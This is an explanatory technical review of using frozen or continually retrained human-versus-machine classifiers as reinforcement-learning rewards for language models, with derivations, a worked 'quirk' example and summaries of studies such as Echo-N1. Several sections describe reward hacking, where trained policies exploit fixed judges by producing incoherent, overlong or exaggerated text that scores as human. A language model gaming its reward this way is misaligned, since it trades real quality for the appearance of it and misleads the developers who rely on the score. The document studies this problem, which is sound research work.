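# Frozen and continually retrained human-versus-machine classifiers as rewards for training language models

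## How a classifier of human and machine text becomes a reward

A human-versus-machine classifier estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Its score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a language model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs with higher rewards. Text that the classifier scores as human gets a higher reward than text it scores as machine-made, so over many rounds the model's writing should become more like human-written examples.

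The classifier only estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text, and a text can look human without being good. If the human examples are longer than the model's answers, length alone will raise the score. How far a model can exploit this depends partly on whether researchers train the classifier once and freeze it or keep retraining it on the model's latest text, which keeps changing the reward.

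In this literature, the policy is the language model being trained, and the demonstrations are the texts it should imitate. The discriminator is the classifier, and its negatives are the policy-written texts it learns to score low. The reference policy is a fixed copy of the starting model, and training penalizes the policy for drifting from it.

### Learning from examples alone

Most reinforcement learning of language models needs more than examples. One common method requires people to judge which of two answers is better, then fits a reward model to their judgments. Another uses an automatic check, such as a program's unit tests, and works only where answers can be checked that way. A developer who wants good short stories, or answers suited to children, may have only a collection of good examples. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) ask in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* whether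 such examples alone can yield a usable reward.

Demonstrations are ordinarily used for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) in a demonstration, given the tokens before it. The model is therefore trained only to continue text that somebody else wrote. In use it has to continue its own text, where fine-tuning never corrected it, and a small early error can grow. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a story-writing model. Its stories resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned model shared more short word sequences with its demonstrations than a classifier-trained model did, but an outside judge model gave it lower grades. A classifier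 is attractive because it can score any text, including what the policy has just written.

The classifier's reward seems to work best as an addition to fine-tuning, or as a substitute when demonstrations are few. Wiliński and colleagues had a judge model compare each trained policy's answers with the original model's. With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the decided comparisons, classifier training alone won 72.1%, and classifier training on top of fine-tuning won 85.8%. With 500 demonstrations, they won 57.9%, 64.6% and 65.5% respectively.

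Many of these "human-versus-machine" classifiers train on no human text. Chi and colleagues took their demonstrations from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) reused 192,014 of those responses. Wiliński and colleagues, despite their title, generated theirs with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which they list as a limitation. Damani and colleagues used programmers' bug fixes and Reddit stories written by humans for two tasks, but used OpenAI's o4-mini for a third, an arithmetic puzzle. In some of the cleanest experiments on frozen and retrained discriminators, therefore, one model imitates a stronger one, and applying the results to human text is an inference. It may well hold, since the training procedure is the same, but a single model's responses probably share one set of habits, unlike the writing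 of thousands of people.

In a control experiment, Wiliński and colleagues measured how well their discriminators could tell GPT-5.1's demonstrations from other answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The discriminators scored 0.875 when a different model wrote the other answers. They scored 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both, using special instructions for the demonstrations and no such instructions for the other answers. A good part of the original separation probably came from which model wrote the text, and the rest from the behavior the instructions asked for.

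Training against a classifier predates today's language models. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained two models together: a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data, and a generator that is trained to produce samples that reduce the discriminator's accuracy. Ho and Ermon applied this scheme to behavior in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), training a policy from examples of an expert's conduct without a reward signal or further access to the expert. Text is harder to train on this way because choosing a word is a discrete step, so the discriminator's gradient cannot flow back through it to the generator. Damani and colleagues credit SeqGAN, by Yu and colleagues (2017), with solving this problem by using a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that needs only a score for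 each finished text.

### Two losses for the discriminator

The discriminator is often a language model. Chi and colleagues start from a copy of the policy and add a small output layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Wiliński and colleagues use a much smaller model, a logistic regression on eight properties of a response, including its length and another model's grades for helpfulness and harmlessness.

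Two loss functions are common, and training lowers whichever one the researchers choose. The logistic loss (also called binary cross-entropy) handles each text separately. Write D for the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a text is a demonstration. Then:

logistic loss = −log D(demonstration) − log(1 − D(policy text))

The loss is about 0.33 if D is 0.9 for the demonstration and 0.2 for the policy's text, and about 1.39 if D is 0.5 for both.

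The pairwise loss, or Bradley-Terry loss after the two statisticians behind it, takes two answers to the same prompt and depends only on the gap between their scores. Here the score s can be any number, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes the gap into the range from 0 to 1:

pairwise loss = −log σ(s(demonstration) − s(policy text))

This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so their absolute level has no meaning. A gap of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, whether the scores are 2 and −1 or 102 and 99.

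With unlimited data and an unrestricted discriminator, the pairwise and logistic losses would both rank the answers to a prompt by the density ratio (how much more probable a text is under the demonstrations than under the negatives). Real discriminators don't meet these conditions, so the choice of loss may matter. Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each loss and had GPT-4o grade the answers on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. On prompts like those in training, the model scored 48.9 with the pairwise loss, 47.9 with the logistic loss and 47.5 with fine-tuning alone. On three other prompt sets, the averages were 47.9, 46.4 and 46.2, respectively. Most of the gain over fine-tuning therefore disappeared with the logistic loss. This is a single comparison at one model size, though, and both Wiliński and colleagues and Damani and colleagues got useful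 rewards from the logistic loss.

The discriminator's output may pass through one more function before it becomes the reward. Chi and colleagues use the raw score. Wiliński and colleagues use log D, which falls without limit as D approaches 0. Damani and colleagues use D itself, because a reward that stays between 0 and 1 makes updates less erratic. They multiply D by the result of a pass-or-fail check on the answer, so a wrong answer gets zero reward however human it looks.

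### From a score to a change in the policy

In a policy-gradient update, the policy writes several responses, the discriminator scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The size of each adjustment depends on the response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly compute the advantage with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, typically four or eight, and the group supplies its own baseline:

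advantage = (score of the response − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 1.12, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would give practically the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns tiny differences in score into full-sized updates, whether or not those differences mean anything. Damani and colleagues leave the division out, following other recent work.

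Adding a constant to every score in a group also changes nothing, so the arbitrary level of pairwise scores does no harm. Ma and colleagues point out that a change in the discriminator affects the policy only if it alters the order or relative spacing of scores within a group. This fits poorly with the discriminator's training, which teaches it to separate demonstrations from policy text, while the update relies on it to separate one policy text from another.

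In a selection experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, discriminators that were good at their original task were only modestly helpful for choosing among one model's answers. Their separation on the original task was 0.833 and 0.910 for the two audiences studied. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers from the model, picked the one with the highest discriminator score, and had a judge compare it with a random other answer from the same batch. The chosen answer won 58.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 54.4 to 61.9). Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help. This is plausible, and the answers sampled from a policy during training can also be too similar.

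The last ingredient is the KL penalty. In place of the reward alone, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each response than the reference policy does. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Chi and colleagues set it to 0.001, as did Ma and colleagues, while Wiliński and colleagues set it to 0.01. Damani and colleagues used 0.001 for stories and no penalty for bug fixes and puzzles.

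### The two schedules

With a frozen discriminator, training goes as follows.

1. Sample responses from the starting policy. These are the negatives.
2. Fit the discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the negatives, then stop updating it.
3. Sample fresh responses from the current policy, score them with the fixed discriminator, and update the policy under the KL penalty.
4. Repeat step 3 until training ends.

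With a retrained discriminator, the fitting moves inside the loop.

1. Fit an initial discriminator on demonstrations and early policy responses.
2. Sample fresh responses from the current policy.
3. Update the discriminator on demonstrations and recent policy responses.
4. Score the fresh responses with the updated discriminator, and update the policy under the KL penalty.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

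Details vary among studies. Chi and colleagues update the policy before the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues give the initial data half the weight in every refit.

The policy trains on text it writes itself, whether the discriminator is frozen or continually retrained. "Frozen" describes only the discriminator, as Wiliński and colleagues state explicitly about their own comparison. Chi and colleagues call their frozen version an "off-policy discriminator" because it trained on text from an earlier state of the policy, but the policy in that experiment still learned from fresh samples. So if a run with a frozen discriminator goes wrong, the likely cause is the reward, not stale policy samples. Ma and colleagues likewise distinguish the policy's update, which requires current responses, from the discriminator's update, which can include old ones.

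Reward models fitted to human preferences usually stay fixed while the policy trains, as Chi and colleagues note. The frozen discriminator is used the same way, but it is trained to predict whether a human or a machine wrote a text instead of which text people prefer.

### Reading AUC

The separation figures above are AUC (area under the curve) values. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen demonstration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen policy text. Ma and colleagues track a similar measure, the share of same-prompt pairs in which the demonstration scores higher, which has the same interpretation.

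An AUC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, means that the policy's texts now outscore the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues recorded an average of 0.076 in one run with a frozen discriminator, so the policy's text scored higher in roughly 92 of every 100 pairings with a demonstration. Perfect imitation would lower AUC only to 0.5, so below that the policy's texts must have more of whatever raises the score than the demonstrations do. Wiliński and colleagues treat such a reversal as a warning sign of reward exploitation, in which the learned score rises but the behavior comes no closer to what the score was supposed to measure.

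Values near 0.5 are harder to interpret because AUC depends on the discriminator. A frozen discriminator's AUC can fall past 0.5 while a newly fitted one would still easily tell the two sources apart. An AUC of 0.5 from a retrained discriminator is better evidence of imitation, but only for the differences that discriminator can detect. The regression that Wiliński and colleagues use responds only to the averages of its eight features, their squares and their products. In one of their retrained runs, a standard measure of distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while AUC rose only from 0.522 to 0.539.

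## What theory predicts for each schedule

The theory starts from an ideal case in which the classifier is as accurate as its data allow and training finds the best policy for the reward. Even then, a policy trained against a frozen classifier matches the demonstrations at only one setting of the KL penalty, and exaggerates them at every weaker setting. Retraining the classifier gives the policy a better target, one close to the demonstrations whenever the penalty is weak, but the policy may oscillate around it without settling.

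### The best possible score

Fix a prompt. Write d(y) for the probability of a response y under the demonstrations and q(y) for its probability under the negatives. If the two kinds of text come in equal numbers, y contributes −d(y) log D(y) − q(y) log(1 − D(y)) to the logistic loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in 2014:

D*(y) = d(y) ÷ (d(y) + q(y))

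The log-odds of this estimate, log(D* ÷ (1 − D*)), equal log(d(y) ÷ q(y)), the logarithm of the density ratio.

Ma and colleagues prove the matching result for the pairwise loss. Take two responses, y and z, and let g be the score of y minus the score of z. With probability d(y)q(z), y is the demonstration and z the negative. With probability d(z)q(y), it is the other way round. Together the two cases contribute

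−d(y)q(z) log σ(g) − d(z)q(y) log σ(−g)

Widening the gap lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when

g = log(d(y) ÷ q(y)) − log(d(z) ÷ q(z))

Every pair of responses sets a condition of this form, and a single score meets them all:

s*(y) = log(d(y) ÷ q(y)) + c

The constant c is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it does not affect a GRPO update. The proof assumes that the set of possible responses is finite, that each response has a positive probability under both sources, and that the classifier can give any response any score.

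In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The best scores are log 4 for A and −log 4 for B, a gap of about 2.77. If the student later matched the teacher, the gap would be zero. The best score for a text therefore depends on the negatives, so it changes when the policy changes or when a developer mixes old negatives with new ones.

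*GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a third loss, training a discriminator to pick the one human continuation of a meeting transcript from a set in which the policy wrote all the others. The chance that a given candidate y is the human one is proportional to d(y) ÷ q(y), so a perfect discriminator would again learn the log density ratio.

### The best policy for a fixed score

If the reward r(y) for each response stays fixed and there is no KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Moving probability from the second-best response to the best always raises the average reward, so the objective does not preserve variety.

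With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where π₀ is the reference policy and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the training objective, which becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the objective is highest at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps and describes the result as well known.

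The policy responds more sharply to the score when the coefficient β is smaller. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues use this result to separate two ways training can fail: it may have the wrong target, or it may never reach its target. The main problem with frozen classifiers is that the target is wrong, while with retrained ones it is the difficulty of reaching a good target.

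### Where a frozen classifier leads

A frozen discriminator learned from the starting policy's text, so its negatives follow the reference policy and its best score is log(d(y) ÷ π₀(y)). Inserting this score into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 − 1/β) × d(y)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". At β = 1 the reference drops out and the policy reproduces the demonstrations exactly. Above 1, the policy is a blend of the two sources. Below 1, the exponent on the reference is negative, so the policy moves past the demonstrations and away from the starting model. At β = 0.5 it is proportional to d² ÷ π₀, and at β = 0.1 to d¹⁰ ÷ π₀⁹.

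As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the text with the largest density ratio, which may not be typical of the demonstrations. Suppose one kind of text makes up 10% of the demonstrations and 5% of the model's output, while another makes up 0.1% of the demonstrations and 0.0001% of the output. Their ratios are 2 and 1,000, so with a weak penalty the policy can collapse onto the rarer kind even if the classifier is perfect.

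Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, built a training method for image models on the β = 1 case. They trained a classifier once to tell real images from a model's, froze it, and used its log-odds as the reward. They write the penalty as λ = 1/β. At λ = 1 and without classifier-free guidance, a sampling aid, training brought four image models closer to real images in 15 of 16 comparisons, which is decent support for the formula.

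But the distance to real images, one measure that was examined more closely, was smallest at λ between 5 and 10 (β between 0.2 and 0.1), not at λ = 1. At λ = 20 the models covered less of the variety in the real images, and by λ = 40 they had collapsed onto whatever the classifier scored highly. The models did overshoot, but at a weaker penalty than the formula gives.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues say that larger values of λ often help the optimization. Another possible reason is that the classifier is underconfident. If the learned score is only a fraction k of the true log density ratio, the policy matches the demonstrations at β = k instead of β = 1. Their classifier was a linear model trained on another model's features, and at larger λ they added a penalty that flattened its score, so it may well have understated the ratio. A developer who sets β to 1 is relying on the classifier's log-odds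 being accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of human texts and 0.1% of the starting model's texts contain some quirk, such as a particular slang word. The classifier's only input is whether the quirk is present, and it uses the exact frequencies. The example is invented, and its figures are calculated from the formulas.

The classifier's score is log(0.05 ÷ 0.001), or 3.91, for a text with the quirk and log(0.95 ÷ 0.999), or −0.05, for a text without it. At β = 1, the trained policy uses the quirk in 5% of its texts, the same rate as people. At β = 0.5, the weight on texts with the quirk is 0.05² ÷ 0.001 = 2.5 and the weight on the rest is 0.95² ÷ 0.999 = 0.90, so the quirk appears in about 73% of texts. At β = 0.1, fewer than one text in 100 trillion lacks the quirk.

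In this example, the classifier is right to treat the quirk as good evidence that a person wrote the text, because the quirk is 50 times as common in human texts as in the starting model's. But including the quirk raises the reward for every text, even though only one human text in 20 contains it.

Among texts with the quirk, and among texts without it, relative probabilities stay the same as in the starting model. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove a general version of this for β = 1. If the classifier has access only to certain features, the best policy matches the demonstrations on those features and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

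In this example, with ties counted as half, the frozen classifier's AUC would be 0.5 at β = 1, 0.16 at β = 0.5 and 0.025 at β = 0.1. An AUC far below 0.5, like the 0.076 that Wiliński and colleagues recorded, doesn't prove that the classifier had a flaw to exploit, because a perfect classifier would produce the same reversal under a weak penalty.

Huang and colleagues observed a reversal with meeting transcripts. They tracked the score of the human continuation minus the score of the policy's best-scoring continuation. This margin became strongly negative with a frozen discriminator and stayed closer to zero with a retrained one. Because the human text is compared with the best of several samples, even perfect imitation would give a somewhat negative margin, so the difference between the two runs is more informative than the margin's sign. Huang and colleagues warn that differences in text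 quality or reward scale could also move the margin.

### Where a retrained classifier leads

Once a retrained discriminator has caught up with the policy, its negatives follow the current policy and its best score is log(d(y) ÷ π(y)). Training can come to rest only at a policy that is already the best response to the score computed from its own text:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (d(y) ÷ π(y))^(1/β)

Collecting the powers of π(y) on one side gives

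π(y) ∝ d(y)^(1/(1+β)) × π₀(y)^(β/(1+β))

Both exponents are positive and sum to one, so the resting point always lies between the starting model and the demonstrations. It falls short of the demonstrations because the reward for moving closer shrinks as the policy approaches them, while the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the starting model. At β = 0.1, the quirk ends up in about 3.5% of the policy's texts, compared with 5% of human texts and nearly 100% of the policy's texts under the frozen score.

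| β | Frozen classifier: share of texts with the quirk | Retrained classifier: share at the resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 4.8% |

A frozen classifier needs a larger β than a retrained one. The β that makes a frozen classifier exact barely moves the policy from its starting point when the classifier is retrained. A β small enough to let a retrained run settle near the demonstrations would ruin a frozen run that continued to its optimum. The language-model studies described so far all set β to 0.01 or less, which suits retraining.

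Actual runs don't reach these end points for two reasons. First, most runs stop long before the policy reaches its optimum, and the theory explains little about how the policy gets there. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in other researchers' experiments. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which changes the effective penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.01, the division has the same effect as making β a hundred times smaller.

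### Why the retrained schedule can oscillate

A resting point is useful only if training gets there. Consider an extreme version of retraining, in which the policy fully optimizes against each classifier before the next refit. It is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of texts with the quirk divided by the share without it. The log-odds are about −2.94 for the demonstrations and −6.91 for the reference policy. After each refit the policy moves to

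new log-odds = reference log-odds + (demonstration log-odds − old log-odds) ÷ β

The formula implies that each round multiplies the policy's signed distance from the resting point by −1/β, so the policy lands on the opposite side each time. If β is below 1, it also lands farther away.

Frozen training is the first round of this process, in which the classifier learns from the starting policy's texts and the policy is then trained against it. At β = 0.5, this round raises the share of the policy's texts with the quirk from 0.1% to 73%. The quirk is then far more common in the policy's texts than in human ones, so the second classifier gives texts with it lower scores, and the policy's rate falls to about one text in 2.8 million. For the third classifier, the quirk is therefore overwhelming evidence of a human author, and it returns in nearly all of the policy's texts.

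When β = 1, the first round reproduces the demonstrations exactly. The refitted classifier then can't distinguish the policy's text from the demonstrations, so it gives every text the same score. That leaves only the KL penalty, which returns the policy to its starting point. The cycle then repeats, and the quirk's rate alternates between 5% and 0.1% forever.

Nobody trains to the optimum between refits, and smaller steps can cure the problem. Suppose the policy covers only a fraction η of the distance, in log-odds, to its optimum before the next refit. Each round then multiplies the error by

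1 − η(1 + β) ÷ β

The error shrinks if this number lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2β ÷ (1 + β)

At β = 0.1, the limit on η is about 0.18. With η = 0.05, the policy approaches the resting point smoothly. With η = 0.15, the quirk's share goes from 0.1% to 28%, then 0.8%, 9%, 1.9% and 5.3%, converging on 3.5%. With η = 0.2, just above the limit, it goes from 0.1% to 73%, then 0.02%, then 95%, and the swings keep growing.

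At β = 0.01 the limit falls to about 0.02. A weaker penalty therefore moves the resting point closer to the demonstrations but allows less policy updating between refits. Anything that weakens the discriminator's response, such as a penalty on its gradient, should allow more updating, because scaling the score down by some factor acts like scaling β up by the same factor.

This simplified model has one feature, no sampling noise and a discriminator that refits perfectly and instantly. A real discriminator takes several updates to catch up, and this delay would probably make oscillation worse, since the policy keeps following an outdated score. The exact limits are therefore of little use for setting up a run. It seems safer to predict only that small policy steps with frequent refits should be steadier than long stretches of training against each classifier.

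### When the classifier is wrong

The predictions so far assume a perfect classifier, but a real one learns only from the texts in its training data. In the pairwise loss, a pair of responses has weight d(y)q(z) + d(z)q(y). If a response is very rare in both sources, every pair that includes it has almost no weight. The loss then hardly constrains the response's score, which depends instead on how the classifier extrapolates.

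Two samples of a long story are practically never identical, so the classifier has to judge almost every new story by its resemblance to the ones it was trained on. That may work well for similar stories. But a few thousand negatives will probably include no example of something the starting model writes once in a million responses, so the classifier may have no sound basis for scoring it.

Suppose the score of some response is too high by ε. Under a frozen classifier, this error multiplies the response's relative probability under the best policy by e^(ε/β), or about 22,000 when ε = 1 and β = 0.1. Under a retrained classifier, the factor at the resting point is e^(ε/(1+β)), or about 2.5 for the same values, even if the same error returns at every refit. The factor is smaller because retraining lowers the score of whatever the policy writes too often, which offsets most of the error.

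The KL penalty protects against classifier errors on rare texts, but the protection shrinks with β. A text with a small probability p under the reference policy needs a score lead of about β × log(1/p) over everything else to make up more than half of the policy's output. For a one-in-a-million text, that lead is 13.8 points at β = 1, 1.4 points at β = 0.1 and 0.14 points at β = 0.01. A classifier could easily be wrong by 0.14 points on a kind of text it has never seen.

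Optimization also samples the classifier's errors in a biased way. The classifier scores some responses too high and others too low, but training makes only the high-scoring ones more likely. Among many unfamiliar responses, those with the highest scores will tend to be the ones whose scores are most inflated. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models fitted to human preferences have the same weakness, since a language model can learn to produce inputs that fool them.

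A policy that samples a few responses per prompt can't jump straight to a one-in-a-million text, so it has to get there through texts that each score a little higher than the last. Classifier errors that no such path reaches may never matter. This is one reason why a short run against a frozen classifier can do well even if a longer run would exploit that classifier.

High accuracy on held-out examples is weak evidence that a classifier will work well as a reward, because those examples come from the same two sources as the training data. Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared four classifiers as rewards for one of their image models. The one they trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy on validation images but gave the worst results. They suggest that a classifier can separate real from generated images by artifacts unrelated to quality. This finding applies only partly to text, because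 their method uses the gradient of the score with respect to the image, while a policy gradient for text uses only the scores of finished responses. A classifier with sensible scores but erratic gradients would therefore do more harm in their setting than in text training.

Retraining supplies the missing data, because the texts that exploit an error become negatives at the next refit. But the correction comes only after the policy has begun to write such texts, and it may not last. Ma and colleagues point out that a discriminator trained only on the latest responses gets no signal about a failure the policy has stopped producing, even if the policy could produce it again. Huang and colleagues claim that retraining lets the reward adapt to newly exploited shortcuts, but they don't guarantee that it eliminates them.

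### How the form of the reward changes the target

The formulas above use the log-odds, log(D ÷ (1 − D)), as the reward. Wiliński and colleagues used log D, and Damani and colleagues used D itself. Damani and colleagues also analyze several such rewards when the discriminator is perfect for the current policy. In that case, D depends only on the ratio d(y) ÷ π(y), and the policy's average reward measures the divergence, or difference, between the distribution of its texts and that of the demonstrations. Each form of the reward corresponds to a different divergence.

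In the table, m is an equal mixture of the policy and the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues do not cover log D, but its row follows from the same substitution. The last column covers the quirk discussed earlier, with a frozen classifier and β = 0.1.

| Reward | Range | Average reward, perfect and current classifier | Quirk share, frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D ÷ (1 − D)) | unlimited in both directions | −KL(π ‖ d) | nearly 100% |
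| −log(1 − D) | from 0 up, no limit | log 2 − KL(π ‖ m) | nearly 100% |
| √(D ÷ (1 − D)) | from 0 up, no limit | 1 − squared Hellinger distance | nearly 100% |
| log D | from 0 down, no limit | KL(π ‖ m) − KL(π ‖ d) − log 2 | 52% |
| D | 0 to 1 | ½ − ¼ × Vincze–Le Cam divergence | 12% |

Each average in the third column is highest when the policy matches the demonstrations. The Hellinger and Vincze–Le Cam measures are zero for identical distributions, as is the KL divergence, but unlike the KL divergence they have upper limits.

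Damani and colleagues chose D partly because it makes updates steadier. Their other reason comes from their pass-or-fail check, which makes the average reward equal to the pass rate times the average in the third column. With the log-odds, that average is never positive, so a policy could increase its overall reward by getting more answers wrong. The logarithm of D has the same defect.

The link between reward and divergence no longer holds when the classifier is frozen. A frozen D depends on how often the starting policy wrote a text, not on how often the current policy does. The average reward is therefore a weighted average of fixed scores, with no term that falls as the policy repeats itself. All five rewards rise with D, so they rank texts in the same order, and without a KL penalty the policy collapses onto the same top-scoring text under each of them.

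The form of the reward still matters with a penalty, because it sets the spacing between scores. The gap between texts with and without the quirk is 3.96 points in log-odds, 0.70 in log D and 0.49 in D. The smaller gaps explain the milder overshoot in the last two rows, but at β = 0.01 these two rewards also push the quirk to nearly 100%. With D as the reward, β = 0.12 would bring the quirk to exactly 5%, but a quirk with a different density ratio would need a different β. Only the log-odds have a single setting, β = 1, that is right for all texts.

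Even with retraining, the divergences in the table only approximately describe the policy updates. Each update treats D as fixed, although a discriminator that was always perfect would change along with the policy. Accounting for that change makes no difference for the log-odds reward, but an update that exactly followed the Vincze–Le Cam divergence would use D² as the reward instead of D. D and D² rank outputs in the same order, so the policy still moves toward the demonstrations, but with a KL penalty it settles at a different point. Huang and colleagues claim no divergence result for their own method.

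A bounded reward such as D also pulls the policy less strongly than the log-odds. Near D = 0.5, where the policy almost matches the demonstrations, D changes only a quarter as fast as the log-odds, so the same β restrains the policy about four times as strongly. In the quirk example with a retrained classifier and β = 0.1, the quirk settles at about 1.5% of texts when the reward is D, compared with 3.5% when it is the log-odds.

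## Single training runs against a frozen judge of human-likeness

Several research groups have trained a language model against a fixed judge of human-likeness without comparing it with a retrained one. Their runs show how a policy exploits a fixed judge in practice. The judge is often a general-purpose language model following a written prompt, so it has never been trained to recognize the policy's text.

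### Echo-N1

The most detailed account is *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a companion chatbot from the start-up NatureSelect. The policy was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that the team first fine-tuned on role play, companion dialogues and general tasks. The reward was 1 if the judge rated a reply more likely to be human than machine-made, and 0 otherwise.

The first judge was a frontier model prompted to give a verdict of human or AI with a confidence figure. The prompt included warnings against disjointed sentences, exaggerated emotion and formulaic phrasing.

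The reward kept rising while the policy's replies grew stranger. One example, which the team translated into English, rejects "secular morality" and then praises the reader effusively: "you are the hero in my heart, you are the light in my eyes". It ends by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled this text human with a confidence of 95. Its written explanation treated the repetition and fragmentation as signs of surging emotion, and the imperfection as evidence of authenticity, even though the prompt had warned about these faults. If a judge can reinterpret any flaw as human feeling, its reward won't stop the text from becoming more flawed.

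Zhang and colleagues kept such outputs as a test set and trained two judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The context-free judge receives only the reply, while the context-aware judge also receives the conversation. To teach a judge to check whether a reply fits the conversation, the team replaced the last reply in some human dialogues with a model's and swapped the last user message between other dialogues.

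| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test texts | Accuracy on the earlier exploiting texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained, context-free | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, context-aware | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The prompted models' low scores in the last column are partly a result of selection, because each text entered that set by fooling a prompted judge. The ordinary test texts are better evidence. The three frontier models performed at about chance or worse on them, if human and machine texts were equally common, so a prompted judge was probably poor even before any policy trained against it.

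The context-free judge failed in training, although it looks like the better reward on these figures. The policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found only the context-aware judge usable, even though it missed more than two-thirds of the old exploits. How well a judge catches exploits of another judge is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in training, since each policy learns to exploit the errors of the judge it trains against.

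The final run is decent evidence that the context-aware judge caused no obvious collapse, but weak evidence that it made the replies more human. The run used the judge for everyday chat and a separate empathy reward for emotional conversations. The reward rose steadily, with no sudden jump. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a public benchmark, the original model scored 2.85, the fine-tuned model 3.08 and the final model 3.12, so most of the gain came before reinforcement learning. An evaluator model preferred the final model's replies to the fine-tuned model's in 65.9% of comparisons, but the empathy reward could account for that.

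The empathy experiments also suggest that high test accuracy doesn't guarantee a good reward. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM, a reward model that outputs a single number, and compared it with their own 32-billion-parameter empathy judge, which reasons in writing and compares each reply with a reference answer. WorldPM was right on 98.0% of test pairs and their judge on 93.3%. But the policy trained on WorldPM's scores soon lengthened its replies to the maximum allowed. WorldPM had apparently learned to reward length itself, because the preferred answers in its training data were usually longer.

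Scoring each reply against a reference answer postponed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Converting WorldPM's output to a yes-or-no reward also delayed it. Under group-relative training, a yes-or-no reward stops pushing the policy once every reply in a group passes, because the advantages are then all zero. This isn't enough by itself to prevent exploitation, since the policy still exploited the prompted human-likeness judge, which also gave a yes-or-no reward.

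### Which differences a policy could copy

A judge can base its reward only on the differences it detects. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured many differences between human and model writing in six kinds of text, including news, fiction and academic writing. They gave each of six models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with the author's own continuation. Their main comparison covered 8,290 texts and 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric.

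GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. Certain obscenities were more than 100 times rarer in model text than in human text. A classifier using only the 66 features misclassified 4.2% of model texts and 9.8% of human texts.

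The base versions of Llama 3, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, used most features at rates closer to human rates. So a human-versus-machine judge probably detects partly the style of a trained assistant rather than machine authorship itself.

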